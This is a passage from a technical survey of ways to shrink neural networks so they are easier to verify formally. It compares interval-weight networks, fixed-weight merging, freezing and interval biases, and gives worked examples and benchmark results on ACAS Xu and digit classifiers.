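|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−8.8, 8.8] | [−4.4, 2.2] | [−4.2, 2.1] |
| 10 | [−8.8, 8.8] | [−2.6, 0.22] | [−2.31, 0.21] |
| 100 | [−8.8, 8.8] | [−2.42, 0.022] | [−2.121, 0.021] |

For the good pairs, input splitting brings the computed range closer to [−2.4, 0], the exact range of that INN. Only splitting the neurons can bring it closer to the trained network's true range of [−2.1, 0]. With all neurons in one group, input splitting doesn't tighten the range, because interval propagation was already exact for that INN.

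Smaller pieces can also make the integer program easier to solve, because more neurons are certain to be active or inactive on each piece. The analyst can set aside every piece on which the requirement holds and split only the rest.

The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. The 1,024 pieces in the toolbox's example correspond to 32 divisions per input. Dividing all five ACAS Xu inputs the same way would give 32⁵, or about 34 million pieces. Halving the range of every pixel in a 28 × 28 image would give 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. Li and colleagues therefore split on hidden neurons instead, treating the active and inactive cases of a ReLU separately. The integer program for an INN already allows this split through its 0-or-1 variables, but fixing whether a merged neuron is active does not narrow its weight intervals.

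## Choosing between interval weights and other reductions with a guarantee

An INN is one of several ways to shrink a network while keeping a guarantee. The alternatives below use single-number weights, which ordinary verifiers accept, but each lacks some advantage of an INN.

| Method | Weights of the small network | Inputs it covers | Outputs it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| INN | Intervals | All | All outputs together |
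| Fixed-weight merging | Single numbers | All non-negative inputs | An upper bound on one output |
| Merge and freeze | Single numbers | A chosen input set | An upper bound on one output |
| Interval biases | Single numbers, with intervals as biases | A chosen input set | All outputs together |

### Merging with fixed weights

To show that one output stays below a threshold, an analyst only needs a small network that never outputs less than the original. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz build one with ordinary weights in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*. Their method works as follows:

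1. Express the requirement as an upper bound on a single output. For example, to check that y₂ is never larger than y₁ and never larger than y₃, add neurons that compute ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and ReLU(y₂ − y₃), and make their sum the new output. It is positive exactly when the requirement fails.
2. Working backwards from the output, split every hidden neuron into up to four copies with the same incoming weights. Each copy keeps outgoing weights of only one sign, and only those leading to neurons that push the final output in the same direction. A larger value of the copy then either always pushes the final output up or always pushes it down.
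3. Merge copies of the same class by adding their outgoing weights. For each incoming connection, take the largest weight if the copies push the output up, and the smallest if they push it down.

A merged neuron that increases the output has a value at least as large as each of its members' values, and one that decreases it has a value no larger than any of theirs, so merging never lowers the output. Merging can shrink each layer to four neurons, but splitting the neurons first makes the layer up to four times larger. An ACAS Xu network can grow from 300 hidden neurons to 1,200 before merging.

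The four-neuron example from the previous section has incoming weights 1, 1.1, 2 and 2.2 and outgoing weights 1, 1, −1 and −1. The first two neurons raise the output, so they merge into one with incoming weight 1.1 and outgoing weight 2. The last two lower it and merge into one with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight −2. The small network computes 2.2x − 4x = −1.8x, which is above the true −2.1x. A second network, built for the negated output, gives the lower bound −2.4x. The two networks together give the same range as the INN with the good pairs, and the classes rule out the bad pairing automatically.

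This merging rule is safe only if the incoming values are nonnegative, which holds after a ReLU but not always at the network's inputs. Suppose two hidden neurons have incoming weights −1 and −2 and outgoing weights of 1. On input −1, their outputs sum to 1 + 2 = 3, but the merged neuron, with incoming weight −1 and outgoing weight 2, gives only 2. As with GINNACER, an analyst can shift the inputs or leave the first hidden layer unmerged. The INN is sound even for negative inputs.

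### Which of the two is tighter

For a single bound, fixed weights often lose less precision because they add the outgoing weights instead of taking a scaled hull. In the earlier example of 50 neurons with outgoing weights of 1 and −1, an INN with one group allows anything from −50 to 50. If the neurons have identical incoming weights, the fixed-weight network computes the exact value, 25 − 25 = 0.

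More generally, for the same partition and non-negative inputs, the fixed-weight bound is never looser than interval propagation through the INN. The positive weights of a group can't add up to more than the group size times its largest weight, and the negative ones only lower the total. (If all the weights are negative, their sum is still at most the group size times the largest one.)

However, an exact analysis of the INN can give a tighter bound than the fixed-weight network. Suppose two hidden neurons have the values 1 and 2 on input 1, two neurons in the next layer each compute their average, and the output is the difference between these averages, which is always 0. An INN that merges the first two neurons replaces them with one neuron whose value h is between 1 and 2, and the integer program computes the output as h − h = 0. The fixed-weight network uses 2 for h where h increases the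 output and 1 where h decreases it, so it outputs 2 − 1 = 1.

### Refining a fixed-weight network

When a counterexample is spurious, the 2020 method separates one original neuron from its group. To choose the neuron, it multiplies the change that merging made to each incoming connection's weight by the change that merging made to the neuron's value on the counterexample, then picks the neuron with the largest product.

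Suppose the four-neuron network must output less than −1.9 on input 1. The small network gives −1.8, which is a false alarm. The products are 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01 for the first neuron, 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.04 for the fourth, and zero for the other two. Splitting off the fourth neuron lowers the output to 2.2 − 2 − 2.2 = −2.0, which proves the requirement. Splitting off the first would lower it only to −1.9, which is not enough.

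Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz tested the method on ACAS Xu with the Marabou verifier and a limit of 20 hours per query. Of 90 queries about two properties, Marabou solved 35 alone and 58 with abstraction. On the queries solved both ways, abstraction cut the median time from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. The final abstract networks were easier to verify even though they were larger than the originals, with an average of 385 neurons compared with 310 (counting inputs and outputs).

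The results were more mixed on 900 queries about small input changes. Abstraction cut the median time from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds on queries that both versions solved, but Marabou solved 893 queries without abstraction and only 805 with it. An analyst with spare processors could run both versions at once and take the first answer.

### Merge and freeze

*Abstraction and Refinement* reduces how much the initial splitting enlarges the network. Its tool, NARv, sorts neurons only by whether they push the output up or down, so the network at most doubles in size. NARv also adds a second way to remove neurons, called freezing, which replaces a neuron with a constant. The constant is the neuron's upper bound on the given input set if the neuron pushes the output up, and its lower bound if it pushes the output down. This constant then becomes part of the next layer's biases.

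Freezing helps when two neurons have very different incoming weights. In the paper's example, the true output is 5, merging two neurons raises it to 15, and freezing one of them raises it only to 7. NARv estimates the loss from each option and picks the option with the smaller loss. But the bounds depend on the input set, so a network with frozen neurons is valid only for that set.

The paper also shows that the order of merges across layers can change the result. Suppose one source neuron has weights 1 and 4 to two target neurons, another has weights 3 and 1, and all four neurons push the output up. Merging the sources first adds their weights to give 4 and 5, and merging the targets then keeps the larger weight, 5. Merging the targets first keeps 4 and 3, and merging the sources then adds these to give 7. Refinement therefore can't undo merges in just any order, so NARv records which steps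 depend on which.

The comparison with the 2020 tool used 900 queries per perturbation size on ACAS Xu, with a one-hour limit. The 2020 tool ran in two modes. One merged as much as possible, and the other stopped merging when the small network violated the requirement on a sampled input.

| Size of input change | NARv | 2020 tool, stopping early | 2020 tool, merging fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 solved | 892 solved | 884 solved |
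| 0.02 | 881 solved | 815 solved | 731 solved |
| 0.03 | 893 solved | 497 solved | 368 solved |
| 0.04 | 886 solved | 327 solved | 233 solved |

NARv's abstract networks had 210 to 271 hidden neurons on average, compared with 684 to 887 for the older tool. The original networks had 300, so only NARv made them smaller on average. Stopping the merging early worked better here than merging fully, although the opposite was true in the 2020 experiments. The best starting size seems to depend on the queries.

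### Moving the error into the biases

Ladner and Althoff's *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* avoids interval weights by using knowledge of the inputs. The method deletes neurons that stay close to a common value on a given input set. It then multiplies each deleted neuron's lower and upper bounds by its outgoing weights and adds the resulting intervals to the next layer's biases.

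This preserves cancellation between known values. If 50 neurons all stay between 0.99 and 1.01, and half of their outgoing weights are 1 and half are −1, deleting them adds the interval [−0.5, 0.5] to the next bias. An INN that merges them into one group would allow any total contribution from −50.5 to 50.5. The method also works for any activation function that acts on one neuron at a time, including tanh, because it needs only correct bounds on each neuron.

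The drawback is that the deleted neurons no longer respond to the input. In the network that computes |x| from ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), deleting both neurons for inputs from −1 to 1 leaves the constant output interval [0, 2]. For inputs from 0.9 to 1, the second neuron is always zero, so deleting it loses no precision.

The program reduces each layer just before analysing it, so it never processes the full-size layer with its more computationally intensive sets. It starts with a very small target size and increases that size if the proof fails. In the worst case, it ends up with the original network.

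On classifiers of handwritten digits with two, four or six hidden layers of 256 neurons, the reduced networks kept 5% to 15% of the neurons on average and were still enough to verify all 100 test images. In these tests, each pixel could change by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ladner and Althoff also report reductions to under 5% when they compress an input image instead of a whole network. On average, 28 neurons replaced the 784 pixels of a digit, and in one example 21 groups replaced the 3,072 colour values of a photograph.

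The share of neurons that remains after reduction rises quickly as the input changes get larger. On a ReLU network with six layers of 200 neurons, about 29% remained for changes of 0.001, 35% for 0.002 and 56% for 0.005. Many of the removed neurons were inactive on the whole input set, and fewer neurons stay inactive as the set grows.

ACAS Xu was harder to reduce. For one property, the reduced network kept 61% of the neurons, and verification took 4.21 seconds instead of 7.38. The program reduced the network once and reused the result for every smaller piece of the input set. Ladner and Althoff contrast this with a later interval-weight method, INNAbstract, which shrinks ACAS Xu networks to 10 neurons but gives output ranges with a radius of up to 10¹⁷.

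### Choosing neurons by similarity

*Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* returns to fixed weights and focuses on choosing which neurons to merge. Its tool, ARVerifier, compares two neurons' ranges, their incoming weights and their values on specific inputs. These inputs come from an attack that searches for violations, so they are close to violating the requirement. Merging stops when the small network violates the requirement on one of them. ARVerifier prefers merges in later layers, because errors made in earlier layers have more layers in which to grow.

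The table shows how ARVerifier affected α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, with a limit of 30 minutes per query. The digit classifiers have 256 neurons per hidden layer, and the inputs change by up to 0.05.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN alone | With ARVerifier |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 186 queries | 186 solved, 7.88 s on average | 186 solved, 9.52 s on average |
| Digits, 2 layers, 25 queries | 25 solved, 0.31 s | 25 solved, 3.26 s |
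| Digits, 4 layers, 25 queries | 19 solved, 497 s | 21 solved, 421 s |
| Digits, 6 layers, 25 queries | 12 solved, 941 s | 16 solved, 838 s |

Abstraction slowed down the easy queries and helped with the hard ones. Over all benchmarks, it reduced α,β-CROWN's total time by 11.6%. The paper also reports a 26.64% improvement over NARv, but it calculates this by dividing the time saved by ARVerifier's time. Dividing by NARv's time, as the paper does in its other comparisons, gives 21%.

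On ACAS Xu, NARv was slightly faster than ARVerifier when both used the VeriNet verifier, taking 9.76 seconds per query compared with 10.82. But VeriNet alone took only 6.18 seconds, so neither reduction was worth using there.

### Proofs that a program can check

A bug in a verifier's code can make its answer wrong. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, by Elboher, Isac and colleagues, addresses this for the interval-bias method with an independent checker. The checker receives the original network, the requirement and the small network. It confirms layer by layer that the remaining weights are unchanged and that each new bias interval equals the deleted neurons' bounds multiplied by their weights. The checker can use exact arithmetic because it doesn't have to search.

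A version of Marabou that produces proofs is used to prove the requirement on the small network. It doesn't accept interval biases directly, but the analyst can write each one as two inequalities or as an extra input that varies within the interval. Producing proofs is slow, so the program first verifies the small network without producing a proof, and produces one only if the verification succeeds.

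Their worked example has five hidden neurons and one output, which is 0.2 when all four inputs are 1. Three of the hidden neurons have the bounds [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and outgoing weights 1, 1 and −5. Deleting them adds −5 · [0.09, 0.11] = [−0.55, −0.45] to the output's bias. The other two contribute

−5 · [0.18, 0.22] + [1.4, 2] = [0.3, 1.1],

so the output range is [−0.25, 0.65]. The paper prints [−0.05, 0.45] instead, and then uses this interval as the bias when it translates the small network for Marabou. With that bias, the output could never fall below 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, which excludes the true output of 0.2. A checker that followed the paper's own rule would catch this mistake.

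The scheme has not yet been implemented or evaluated. The corresponding check for an INN is simpler because it compares concrete weights with intervals and needs no bounds on the neurons' values.

### Current verifiers on ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu networks are no longer hard enough to verify to justify shrinking them, as they were in 2019. In the ARVerifier experiments, α,β-CROWN and VeriNet each solved all 186 standard queries in less than 10 seconds on average, and VeriNet did so without a graphics card. Marabou, run on its own, solved 180 and took about two and a half minutes per query.

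α,β-CROWN also won the 2026 verification competition. It bounds the neurons with linear functions and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Ladner and colleagues reproduce descriptions of all thirteen competing tools, and none mentions merging neurons into interval weights. The sixth-placed tool, CORA, comes from Ladner and Althoff's university, and even its description leaves out their network reduction. The fifth-placed tool, NNV, can analyse uncertain weights, but it does so to study disturbances to a network's weights and not to make the network smaller.

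Other recent work on interval weights, such as research on retrained networks and counterfactual explanations, also uses intervals to represent weights that are actually uncertain. This use may be more promising than abstraction, because the intervals can be narrow and no other method in this section covers uncertain weights.

The competition now includes a benchmark called Relusplitter, which rewrites ACAS Xu and other networks so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify. It would be a good test for network reductions, since each rewritten network is known to have an equivalent that is easier to verify.

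### When to use an INN

For a network the size of ACAS Xu, an analyst should start with an ordinary verifier and no reduction. Reduction is worth trying when the verifier runs out of time, as α,β-CROWN did on about half of the hardest digit queries.

Fixed weights are the better choice if the requirement is an upper bound on one output or can be rewritten as one. They work with any ordinary verifier, and the tools already refine the network automatically. For a small region around one input, such as slight changes to an image, interval biases are likely to remove more neurons. They are also the safer choice for tanh networks, where the INN guarantee fails without a shift.

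An INN makes the most sense when an analyst has many input sets and many requirements that involve several outputs, because a single INN covers all of them. Fixed-weight merging would need ten small networks to bound all five ACAS Xu scores from both sides. The INN also keeps some relations between outputs, which helps with requirements that compare scores.

Reuse saves little time, though, because the analyst needs ten solver runs for those ten bounds with either method, and solving takes far longer than building the small networks. An INN therefore has to make each run faster and still give bounds tight enough to prove the requirement. Published INNs for ACAS Xu have not given bounds that tight for the standard requirements.

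An INN is more likely to succeed on a network with many near-duplicate neurons, because merging them produces narrow weight intervals. The analyst can test this with little compute by running interval propagation on both the INN and the original network. If the INN's output range is only slightly wider, merging has lost little precision, and a more exact analysis of the INN may be worth the time. If it is thousands of times wider, the analyst should use a finer partition or another method.
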